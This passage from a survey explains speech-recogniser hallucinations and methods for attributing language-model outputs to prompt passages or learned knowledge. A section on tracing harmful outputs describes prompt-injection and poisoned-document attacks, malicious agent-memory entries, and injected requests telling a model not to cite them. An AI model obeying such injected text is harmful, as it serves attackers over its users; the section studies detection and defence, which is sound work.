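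Segments from speakers with aphasia, who already have difficulty making themselves understood, contained invented text more often than segments from other speakers (1.7% compared with 1.2%). Pauses are a likely reason, because segments with a larger share of time without speech were more likely to contain invented text, even after the researchers accounted for aphasia, age and other characteristics.

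Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. They found no comparable inventions and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected these segments because Whisper invented text for them, so the other systems could have invented text for segments they didn't test. In December 2023, after an update, Whisper invented text for only 12 of the 187.

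Later work shows that other companies' speech recognisers also invent text. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) collected transcripts of corporate earnings calls from seven recognisers, four based on Whisper and three from Nvidia. Annotators found invented text from all seven, in 21% to 44% of the recordings. The researchers had chosen recordings on which the systems disagreed most, so these rates are far higher than in ordinary use. On average, a system's ten most frequent inventions, typically phrases such as "thank you" and "okay", made up 55% of its cases. Many were harmless fillers, but a language model classified more than a quarter of each system's inventions as seriously distorting the meaning.

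### Recordings without speech

If a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty and every word is an addition. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) used such recordings to list the text Whisper most often hallucinates. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites this earlier research for a hallucination rate of 40.3% in Whisper large-v3. Other systems also add text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four existing recognisers produced text for 25% to 36% of files that should have had none.

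In these cases the words must come from what the model learned, but the audio can still influence which words it outputs. For example, Whisper's made-up text includes applause markers and imitations of animal sounds.

Researchers can reduce these inventions by changing the model's internal computation. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that adjusting a few attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, reduced them by more than 80%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of Whisper's audio encoder and cut the hallucination rate for large-v3 from 87% to 27%. Their starting rate is much higher than the 40.3% cited earlier, which suggests that such rates depend heavily on the recordings.

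### Detecting invented transcripts

It's harder to detect inventions in recordings that do contain speech. Jasiński and colleagues compared several detectors on the HALAS transcripts from Whisper large-v3. One classifier used text measures, such as the number of words that differ from a correct human transcript, and had an AUC of 87.8%. It did much worse without the human transcript, which is normally unavailable in use. A probe trained on Whisper's decoder activations reached 85.0% without needing a correct transcript. Combining the classifier and the probe raised the AUC to 90.0%, with a precision of 71% and a recall of 66%.

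These results imply that the combined detector wrongly flags about 5% of transcripts that contain no invented text, so if only 1.4% of transcripts contained invented text, its precision would fall to about 16%. The text classifier, the probe and a language-model judge also missed some inventions, almost all of them single words such as "was" or "the".

*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) tested a measure similar to source contribution. For each attention head, the measure divides the attention on the audio by the total attention on the audio and the text already written. A small classifier then combines the ratios from all heads. On recordings of parliamentary speeches, the classifier detected hallucinations by the model Voxtral-3B with an average precision across thresholds of 0.67, compared with 0.44 for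 the best uncertainty measure.

However, the best attention-based classifiers trained on transcription were almost useless for speech translation. Average precision was 0.08 for Voxtral-3B, compared with 0.05 for guessing. The researchers had labelled hallucinations differently for the two tasks, which may explain part of the failure. Until someone separates the effect of the labelling from the effect of changing the task, an auditor shouldn't assume that such a detector will work on a new task.

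Waldendorf and colleagues also show an example of a hallucination in which attention stays on the beginning of the audio instead of moving along with the words. This resembles the static pattern that Xu and colleagues found in translation.

### Correct words that depend little on their audio

A low source contribution is also common in correct transcripts. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, replaced the audio of one word with silence and measured how much less probable the word became. For each token $b_t$ of the word, they computed

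$$\Delta_t = \log \frac{p(b_t \mid b_{<t},\, x)}{p(b_t \mid b_{<t},\, \tilde{x})}$$

Here *x* is the original recording, $\tilde{x}$ is the edited one, and $b_{<t}$ is the correct transcript up to that point. The researchers averaged the values over the word's tokens. They called the contribution low if the edit left the probability at half its original value or higher, for example if it fell from 0.8 to 0.5.

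Across six systems, 33% to 49% of correctly recognised single words had a low contribution. The measure predicted which words would still appear when the researchers let the systems transcribe the edited recordings. About 80% of the words in the lowest fifth by contribution appeared, compared with 1% in the highest fifth. But the measure had no clear relationship with a system's overall error rate. In translation, 45% of non-toxic words also fell below the threshold, so a low contribution is often normal.

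A low score doesn't mean that a word came from the weights alone, because the rest of the sentence was still audible and may have made the word easy to guess. The method also can't score an invented phrase, because it needs to know which stretch of audio corresponds to each word, and an invented phrase has none. A researcher would have to decide what else to remove.

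## Removing parts of the prompt to see what changes

Sailor and colleagues silenced one word of a recording to see how much the transcript depended on it. Researchers can do the same with general-purpose models by deleting a passage from the prompt, running the model again and measuring how the answer changes. This tests cause more directly than dividing up a single prediction does, because the model processes the shortened prompt. Most versions need only the probabilities of the output tokens, not the model's weights or activations.

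### Leave-one-out

The simplest method deletes one passage at a time and keeps the original response fixed. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of passage $s_i$ as

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

*R* is the response, *Q* is the question and *C* is the context supplied with the question. If deleting a passage lowers the probability of the response from 0.6 to 0.03, the score is 3.0. If the deletion makes the response more probable, the score is negative. Leave-one-out can therefore show that a passage made the response less probable, which ALTI+ and the alpha-beta rule cannot.

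The score applies only to the exact wording of *R*. If deleting a passage makes a piece of dangerous advice 20 times less probable, the model might still give the same advice in other words. Checking this requires generating new answers without the passage. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a test that removes one part of a prompt, samples five new answers and counts how many differ from the original. One prompt asks how many hours two people need for a 360-piece puzzle. The correct answer is 1. When the researchers removed the number of pieces and the working speeds, the model still answered 1 in four of five samples, presumably by guessing. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model had not used the passage.

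### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes random combinations of sentences. Suppose a prompt contains three sentences about a museum:

1. The museum closes at 5 pm.
2. It has a café on the ground floor.
3. On Fridays it stays open until 9 pm.

The user asks for the Friday closing time, and the model answers "9 pm". Keeping or removing each of the three sentences gives only eight possible prompts, so we can try them all. Suppose we get the following results, where the log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).

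| Sentences kept | Probability of "9 pm" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.95 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.95 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.05 | −3 |
| 2 | 0.02 | −4 |
| None | 0.02 | −4 |

ContextCite fits a linear model to the log-odds:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the prompt keeps sentence *i* and 0 if not, and the coefficient $w_i$ is the sentence's score. In this example, *b* = −4 and coefficients of 1, 0 and 6 fit exactly. Leave-one-out would give scores of 0.08, 0 and 3.0. Sentence 1 looks almost irrelevant under leave-one-out because the response is already so probable without it that adding it hardly raises the probability. Log-odds have no upper limit, so they don't compress such differences.

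The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients. Over *n* trial prompts, with $y_j$ the log-odds for prompt *j* and $\hat{y}_j$ the prediction, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - \hat{y}_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

This sets the coefficients of unimportant sentences to exactly zero. With the penalty Cohen-Wang and colleagues use (λ = 0.01), the three scores would be 0.96, 0 and 5.96.

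A real prompt has too many combinations of sentences to try them all, so ContextCite samples some at random, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number. In one example, 32 samples were enough for a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite can also score one statement in a long reply, using the probability of that statement given the reply up to that point.

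### How well the scores predict deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two question-answering datasets and one news summary dataset, with up to 1,000 examples from each. They first deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less probable the response became. They then deleted random sets of sentences and predicted the effect by adding up the scores of the sentences that remained. The rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities is called the linear datamodeling score, and it would be 1 in the museum example.

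With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or outperformed scores based on attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Attention weights came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. Leave-one-out by definition finds the one sentence whose deletion matters most, but it needs a run for every sentence. Predictions were less accurate when the researchers scored individual words instead of sentences, perhaps because words depend more on each other.

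The researchers also used the scores to check answers. If the sentences that caused an answer don't support it, the answer may well be wrong. They gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences and asked it whether its own answer followed from them. The model's probability of saying "yes" separated correct from incorrect answers much better than when it had the whole context. Part of this improvement may come from the shorter prompt. The researchers didn't test equally short prompts chosen some other way, and shortening the context with the scores also improved the answers themselves.

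### Shapley values and redundant passages

Leave-one-out fails when either of two passages is enough to produce the answer. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about the release date of the second season of *Andor*. One passage states the date, and another is an injected instruction to output the same date. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 if the prompt contains at least one of the passages, and 0.1 if it contains neither. Deleting either passage leaves the probability at 0.9, so both get a score of zero.

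Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by adding the passages to an empty context one at a time. A passage's value is the average increase in probability when it is added, over all possible orders. For *n* passages in a set *T*,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq T \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

where $v(S)$ is the probability of the response when the context contains only the passages in *S*. In the *Andor* example, whichever passage comes first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 0.4.

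Shapley values can be the same in this case as in one where the model needs both passages. Suppose one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. If the probability of this answer is 0.9 with both passages and 0.1 otherwise, whichever passage is added second raises it by 0.8, so each again has a value of 0.4. Deleting either passage would stop this answer, whereas the *Andor* answer would remain until both were deleted. Anyone deciding what to delete should therefore also test the deletion.

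Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect ContextCite's linear model to fail when many sentences contain the same information. If five sentences do, a random deletion removes all five only once in 32 attempts on average, so the method may hardly ever test a prompt that changes the answer.

### Reducing the number of runs

Leave-one-out needs one run of the model for each passage and one for the full prompt. Liu and colleagues reduce this cost in three ways:

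- **Caching:** two prompts that begin with the same text share the computation for that text. Reusing it made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast in practice.
- **Working from large to small:** AttriBoT first deletes whole paragraphs, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered.
- **A smaller model:** a small model from the same family calculates the scores for a response that the large model wrote.

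Combining these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times as fast. On a question-answering dataset, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. The effect of deleting a paragraph also had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. Both results come from ordinary questions, and the small model could easily give misleading scores if the large model had an unusual harmful tendency that the small one lacked.

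TracLLM applies a similar search to Shapley values. It divides the context into groups of passages, scores each group, keeps the *K* highest-scoring groups and splits each in half, repeating until *K* single passages remain. Within this search, it uses the highest of three scores: the Shapley value, the leave-one-out score, and the probability of the response when a passage is the only context. For a 40,000-word context, calculating Shapley values directly took 18 times as long.

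These shortcuts don't guarantee accurate estimates. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves an error bound for a method that estimates all leave-one-out scores at once. The number of runs it needs for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The proof assumes that the effects of interactions among many tokens shrink quickly, which the researchers found compatible with the behaviour of a small Llama model. The method differentiates through the network, so it requires access to the model's internals. Since it estimates leave-one-out scores, it would also give redundant passages scores near zero.

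### ARC-JSD

Leave-one-out looks only at the tokens the model wrote. ARC-JSD, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, compares the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. Let *P* be the model's distribution for the next token with the full context, *P′* the distribution after deleting one sentence, and *M* the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

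$$\text{JSD}(P, P') = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_w P(w) \log_2 \frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_w P'(w) \log_2 \frac{P'(w)}{M(w)}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's next-token distributions with and without a sentence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no token in common. The sentence's score is the sum of these divergences over all tokens of the response. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers that a mosquito has two wings, and the context mentions "a pair of wings". Suppose the model gives "two" a probability of 0.9 and "four" 0.1, and deleting the sentence that contains this phrase makes them equally likely. The divergence at this token is then 0.15 bits.

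The divergence is never negative, so a sentence that made the response less likely can score as high as one that caused it. If a system prompt forbids dangerous advice and the model gives it anyway, deleting the prohibition might change the distribution a lot. ARC-JSD could then rank the prohibition first, while leave-one-out would give it a negative score.

Li and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked sentence was one that human annotators had marked as containing the answer. ARC-JSD was on average about 11% more accurate than ContextCite and two other methods, and up to three times as fast. But ARC-JSD needs a run for every sentence, so ContextCite with 32 runs takes less compute for long contexts. Like the test of AttnLRP, this test relies on labels for which text supports the answer, and that text may not be what caused the answer.

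The researchers also used the divergence to locate the parts of the network involved. They converted the output of each attention head and feed-forward block into token probabilities, with and without the top sentence, and ranked the components by how much these probabilities changed. The highest-ranked heads were mostly in the upper layers. Switching off the top ten heads changed the model's output by 2.23 on this measure, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random results had a spread of 0.76, so the difference is suggestive but not decisive.

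A second test gives better evidence. The researchers weakened five top-ranked heads and feed-forward blocks when these seemed to push the model away from its response. On 200 difficult questions, this reduced the proportion of answers that contradicted a correct passage from 13.4% to 8.2%, while weakening random components reduced it only to 12.7%.

### With and without the whole input

Every passage can get a low score for at least two reasons. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B correctly names the party of the Australian politician Robert Askin when given a long Wikipedia article. No sentence in the article scores above 0.04, while the top sentence for a news summary scores 34.3. The model may have already known the party, or the article may mention it so often that deleting some of the sentences made no difference.

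Deleting the entire article would help distinguish these explanations. If the answer remains probable without it, the model didn't need the article. Wang and colleagues propose the same check for TracLLM. *HalOmi* used a similar comparison to detect hallucinated words in translation. It subtracted a token's log-probability with an empty source from its log-probability with the real one. The difference is a form of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely one thing becomes given another. Strictly, the probability without the source should be averaged over all possible sources, but an empty source is a convenient substitute. Sarti and colleagues introduced PECoRe in 2023. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, it also compares a translation model's predictions with and without context. MIRAGE extended this work to question answering. According to Li and colleagues,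 it finds tokens whose probabilities shift when the context is present, then uses gradients to locate the passages responsible.

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, instead measure how certain the model is. Their system, CK-PLUG, calculates the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are plausible. The confidence gain is the fall in entropy when the context is added:

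$$\text{gain} = H(p_{\text{without}}) - H(p_{\text{with}}), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_w p(w) \log p(w)$$

A negative gain means that the context made the model less certain, which Bi and colleagues treat as a sign that the context conflicts with knowledge stored in the model's weights. By adjusting the probabilities of tokens with negative gain, they could vary how often Llama-3-8B answered from memory between 9.9% and 71.9%, compared with 42.1% normally. But the gain can miss a conflict when the model confidently follows the context. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, and adding the context reverses the two. The entropy is the same, so the gain is zero, but the mutual information for "Lyon" is 2.2, which correctly shows that the word depends on the context.

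As with LRP shares, an output can depend on the input even when the input doesn't contain the output's content. Deleting the question "What is the capital of Australia?" makes the answer "Canberra" much less probable, although the question never mentions Canberra. An auditor therefore has to read the high-scoring passage to see whether it contains the harmful content, a request for it, or only something that triggers it.

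### Tracing a harmful output to injected text

These methods suit an auditor best when an outsider has put text into the prompt. The auditor already has the harmful output and all the suspect passages, and deleting the right passages should stop the output. Wang and colleagues mention a case in which Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The advice came from a joke comment on Reddit that was in the model's context.

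Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on three kinds of injected text. The injected sentence had the highest score in 90% of cases with handwritten instructions, 85% with one type of computer-optimised text and 99% with another. The first two figures come from about 20 cases each and the third from 91, so the paper's overall figure of more than 95% mainly reflects the third.

One of ContextCite's apparent mistakes was probably correct. The researchers had inserted text designed to cause a refusal into an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and Phi-3-mini refused to summarise it. ContextCite gave its top score to an original sentence about a man who had set himself on fire in protest against the Vietnam War, instead of the inserted text. The model also refused without the inserted text, so the attack wasn't needed to explain the refusal.

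Wang and colleagues compared more methods on long documents. In one test, they inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in each document and split the text into 100-word passages. In another, they added five false documents to a searchable collection and gave the model the 50 documents most relevant to the question. Each method named five passages. The table shows the share of those passages that were malicious and the average time per output, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model.

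| Method | Precision, instructions | Seconds | Precision, false documents | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Asking the model to cite | 0.22 | 2 | 0.74 | 1 |

Leave-one-out did badly because any of the five copies could produce the answer on its own. This test is close to the worst case for leave-one-out, and the results don't show how it would do with a single injected instruction.

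Giving the model each passage alone worked as well as TracLLM for the repeated instructions and took about a hundredth of the time. It failed when the attack needed two passages. In one such attack, the first passage stated Bob's favourite phrase and the second told the model to output it. Testing each passage alone found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%. It would be sensible to test each passage alone first and use TracLLM if no single passage reproduces the output.

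Asking the model for its sources is risky because an attacker can influence the reply. GPT-4o cited false documents with a precision of 0.88, but its precision fell to 0.50 when each document also contained a request not to cite it.

The best evidence that TracLLM finds the passages that cause an output comes from deleting those passages. With three malicious instructions per document, attacks succeeded in 77–96% of cases across three datasets. Deleting the five passages it ranked highest reduced this to 0–3%. For attacks using false documents, success fell from 39–68% to 7–19%, close to the 5–17% of cases in which the model gave the attacker's answer without any attack. In a similar test on a healthcare agent, malicious entries in the agent's memory caused the attacker's intended action in 93% of cases, and deleting the top five entries prevented it every time.

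However, all of these prompts contained a passage that caused the harmful output, and TracLLM always returns *K* passages, even when no passage is responsible. Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no passage if every score is below 0.02 bits. An auditor could also delete the returned passages and check whether the harmful output disappears.

*CausalArmor* (2026) applies leave-one-out to agents while they run. If an injected instruction takes over, the action should depend less on the user's request and more on the untrusted text, and this shift triggers a defence. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) shows that legitimate work can cause the same shift. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice and the agent looks up her account number, the payment depends on the tool's result even though the user authorised it. Removal scores can show what influenced an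 action, but what the user authorised has to be established separately.

### Comparing the texts alone

Another approach compares the response with the context, without running the model again. CoPE, from *Lost-in-the-Later* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2025), splits both into short factual statements. A separate language model estimates whether each statement in the response follows from the context. CoPE labels the statement contextual if its score exceeds 0.7 and parametric otherwise.

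Tao and colleagues gave six models up to 50 sentences from Wikipedia articles and asked them to write about the topic. The share of content that the context entailed rose as the context grew, and for most models it levelled off at 70% to 75% in English. The two reasoning models, o3 and Qwen3 235B, reached only about 55%. Content that the context didn't entail became more common towards the end of a response, which fits the finding that translation models rely more on the text they have already generated as a translation gets longer.

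These percentages, like a matching citation, can't show what caused the content, because CoPE labels a statement contextual even if the model would have written it without the context. It labels everything else parametric, including new inferences from the context that the entailment model missed. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the labels describe only the output.

One of their experiments offers some causal evidence. For 20 topics, they made every context sentence false by swapping names of people or places. The share of generated content that matched the context fell only from 72% to 69% for GPT-4o, and from 76% to 65% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models are unlikely to have learned these false statements in training, so most of the content that matched the altered context probably came from the prompt.

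### Practical limits

Deleting text can create a prompt that nobody would write, and it can change the meaning of the sentences that remain. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" means John, and the model's answer may change for that reason.

The scores also depend on how the auditor divides the prompt into passages. If an injected instruction runs across two passages, each may have no effect on its own. ContextCite leaves the question in place, and TracLLM scores only the context. Neither would reveal that the system prompt caused a harmful answer unless the auditor also treated the system prompt as a passage to delete.

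Earlier parts of a reply can also hide a source. A model might write that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The birth year came from the context, but removing the context may not change the stated age, because the first statement remains in the prompt. This is another reason to analyse the point where a reply first turns harmful. Scores are also unreliable for content the model learned in training, as Trinh and colleagues found in experiments discussed below.

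The extra computation is less of a problem for an investigation than for routine use. ContextCite with 32 deletions takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the response, but the deletions can be run in parallel, and the same runs can be used to analyze every statement in the response. An agent's harmful action may depend on a long series of earlier steps, so some researchers instead replay whole episodes with edited prompts, as described below.

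Many commercial services don't reveal the probability of a given response. For these, Wang and colleagues generate a new answer after each deletion and measure its similarity to the original with BLEU. With three injected instructions, this version of TracLLM found 90% of the malicious passages for GPT-4o-mini, about as many as the ordinary version found for Llama. The answers in this test were short. In a long reply, the wording can vary a lot while the harmful content stays the same, which would lower the BLEU score even though the content had not changed.

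## Experiments in which the source of the knowledge is known

Suppose a response has a log-probability of −2 with the full prompt. If deleting a passage lowers this to −9, the response becomes about 1,100 times less probable, so the passage clearly mattered. If the log-probability falls only to −2.1, the response is still about 90% as probable as before. The passage may be irrelevant or, like the pandas page described earlier, it may contain information the model learned in training.

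The score alone can't distinguish these two cases. Researchers can distinguish them by controlling whether a fact is in the prompt, the weights or both. Some train facts into a model. Others test which facts a model already knows, then remove those facts from the prompt or contradict them there.

### Training a model on the passages

Trinh and colleagues calculated attribution scores for a set of passages, trained each model on some of the text and calculated the scores again. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B.

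The WMDP-Cyber++ dataset contains 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six relevant passages. Three passages come from the fine-tuning text and are labeled "in-weight". The other three come from text left out of the fine-tuning and are labeled "in-context". GPT-4o joined the six passages in random order into one continuous document.

The models learned from the fine-tuning. Without any passages, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

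The researchers tested three methods that delete parts of the prompt (ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM) and one that compares the activations of output tokens with those of context tokens (TokenShapley). After fine-tuning, the scores of the three deletion methods shifted downwards, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly.

The ranking of the passages changed too. The researchers measured this with rank-biased overlap:

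$$\text{RBO} = (1-\rho) \sum_{d \ge 1} \rho^{\,d-1} A_d$$

$A_d$ is the proportion of passages that appear in the top *d* places of both rankings. With ρ = 0.5, each further place counts half as much as the one before. Identical rankings score 1. The rankings before and after fine-tuning scored between 0.34 and 0.56, depending on the method and model. Two random rankings of six passages average about 0.33, so in the worst cases the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one.

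Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its rank even if the model has also learned its content. But if the scores are meant to measure the text's effect, they should change, because the fine-tuned model relies on the passages less. Fine-tuning on unrelated text might also change the rankings, but the study didn't test this.

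The usual tests of attribution methods would not reveal the problem, because they also measure how the response's probability changes after a deletion. ContextCite did very well on one of these tests, with a linear datamodeling score of 0.97 for Llama on a question-answering dataset. The researchers therefore added a test based on accuracy. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly without passages, 60% with all six, 52% with only the top-ranked passage and 56% with the other five. The top passage alone then recovers 12 of the 20 percentage points gained (0.6), but removing it loses only 4 (0.2).

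For Qwen3 32B before fine-tuning, TracLLM's top three passages recovered the whole gain, but removing them lost only 44% of it, so the other three passages evidently contained some of the same information. TracLLM did best on this test in seven of nine comparisons, even though its rankings were among the least stable after fine-tuning.

### Trying to tell the two sources apart

Attribution methods give each passage a score, so Trinh and colleagues added rules that turn the scores into labels for where the passage's knowledge is stored. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, the rule labels a passage in-context if it has at least one sixth of the total positive score, an equal share for six passages, and in-weight otherwise. If the six scores are 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the first two passages are in-context and the other four are in-weight.

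For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule also considers how well the model can produce the response without any passages. It labels a passage in-context if

$$s \ge p\,(1 - s)$$

where *s* is the passage's score divided by the highest score, and *p*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the model does without passages. If *p* is 0.8, a passage needs an *s* of at least 0.44. If *p* is 0.2, 0.17 is enough.

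The best combination, TokenShapley with Llama, labelled 52% of the passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For the two smaller models, the AUC of the scores was also about 0.5, so no threshold would have worked much better.

However, the test made in-context and in-weight passages very hard to separate. It used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without passages and the original model could not. For these questions, deleting an in-context passage may have as little effect as deleting an in-weight one, because the fine-tuned model can answer without either. A perfectly accurate deletion score could therefore still fail the test. The rules also label every low-scoring passage in-weight, including irrelevant ones. The result is good evidence that these scores don't show where knowledge is stored, but weaker evidence that the methods misjudge the effect of the text.

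Fine-tuning is also only a proxy for pretraining, the original training on a very large body of text. The researchers chose it because developers rarely publish their pretraining data, but a model may handle a fact learned from a small specialised corpus differently from one learned from thousands of web pages. The original models may also have seen some of the "in-context" passages in pretraining. The paper describes the questions and answers as drawn from the fine-tuning data, so the models may have memorised some answers without learning the content of the passages.

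### A probe trained on answers with one possible source

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers also use probes to look for deception, as discussed below. Brink, Boer and Ulmer trained one to recognise whether an answer comes from the prompt or the weights. This required examples in which only one of the two could have supplied the answer. They created these automatically from Wikipedia and called the dataset AttriWiki. The method works as follows, using a passage about the Battle of Evesham that names King Henry III:

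1. Test whether the model can name the king without being told. The researchers use a direct question, a short dialogue and the passage cut off just before the name. One correct answer is enough for the name to count as known.
2. If the model knows the name, delete every mention of it from the passage. The answer then has to come from the weights.
3. If the model doesn't know the name, leave it in the passage and delete a different name, so that a deletion doesn't give away the label. The answer then has to come from the prompt.
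4. Add an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, and record the activations while the model completes it.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples each for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The main probe applies logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to a weighted average of the activation vectors from all layers.

The researchers report F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), averaged over the two classes. The probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Using only the final layer lowered the first-token score to about 0.84. Classifiers given only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording helps predict the label, but much less than the activations do.

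The researchers then applied the probe to questions from other datasets without retraining it.

| Questions | Possible source of the answer | Probe's result |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer, relevant passage | Prompt | 92–99.6% correct |
| General questions, no passage | Weights | 95.5–99.6% correct |
| Known answer, irrelevant passage | Weights | 92% labelled "weights" |
| Irrelevant passage that contains the answer's exact words | Weights, if the passage is truly irrelevant | 72% correct |
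| Known answer, relevant passage | Either | 87% labelled "prompt" |

A probe that detected only whether the prompt contained a passage would do perfectly on the first two tests, but the third shows that the probe detected more than this. On the fourth, the probe often made errors because the answer's words appeared in the prompt. A small neural network, which had done slightly better than the linear probe on AttriWiki, fell to 54%.

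The last test has no known correct answer. Brink, Boer and Ulmer take its result to mean that models usually rely on the prompt when both sources are available. The probe might instead favour "prompt" whenever the answer appears in the prompt, as the fourth test suggests it sometimes does. This is a problem for auditors because deletion scores are also ambiguous when both the prompt and the model contain the fact.

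The probe also worked fairly well when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned in training. Its F1 scores were 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier probe trained specifically on such conflicts. The results varied by subject, though. On facts about companies and their products, which AttriWiki hardly covers, the score for Mistral was only 0.37.

Errors were more frequent when the model used the wrong source. When it needed its own knowledge but the probe indicated that it had relied on a misleading passage, errors were up to about 70% more frequent. When it needed the passage but relied on its own knowledge, they were about 30% more frequent. An error rate of 20% would rise to as much as 34% in the first case and to about 26% in the second. Using the wrong source may not have caused these errors, since an unusually difficult question could lead to both. Many answers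 were wrong even when the model used the right source.

Running the probe costs almost nothing, but each new model requires its own. For Qwen, generating the additional data cost $2.33 in GPT-4o-mini fees and took up to ten hours on one graphics processor. A more serious limitation for auditors is that the probe works best on short factual answers. The paper reports that it performs worse when the output has no clear name to examine, as would often be true of a paragraph of harmful advice.

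### Comparing activations with and without a document

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compare a model's activations when a document is in the prompt with its activations when the document is missing. For each of several layers, they calculate

$$\text{shift}_\ell = \left(h_\ell^{\text{with}} - h_\ell^{\text{without}}\right) \cdot v_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at the last token in layer ℓ, and $v_\ell$ is the direction in which these differences vary most across 100 examples. A classifier combines the shifts to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

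The main test used 250 short Wikipedia passages and nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The passages that counted as training data dated from before March 2017, and the others from after February 2018. The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Standard methods based on the probability the model assigns to the document's text scored 0.55 to 0.60.

A document's presence in the training data doesn't show that the model answered from memory. The model could have been trained on the document and still have taken its answer from the copy in the prompt. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their method can't determine which source an individual response came from.

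The method's ability to detect training data is also uncertain. On another benchmark, MIMIR, its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55, no better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to differences in where MIMIR's two groups of documents come from, but such differences would normally make the groups easier to separate. The models may instead have seen both groups in training, since both contain Wikipedia text, or the classifier may partly detect how recent a Wikipedia passage is. A control with passages on more similar topics changed the AUC by at most 0.06 in three models, which is evidence against an effect of topic but doesn't remove the difference in dates.

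*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that such comparisons can reflect use of the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned one version of each model on instructions with relevant documents and another on instructions without them. The first version was on average 5.5 percentage points more accurate than the second when documents were available at test time, but less accurate when they were not.

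Accordingly, adding a document changed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B much more in the version trained with documents. The average cosine similarity between activations with and without the document was 0.55 in that version and 0.83 in the other. The version trained with documents also gave its highest attention to the document for 61% of output tokens, compared with 24% for the other.

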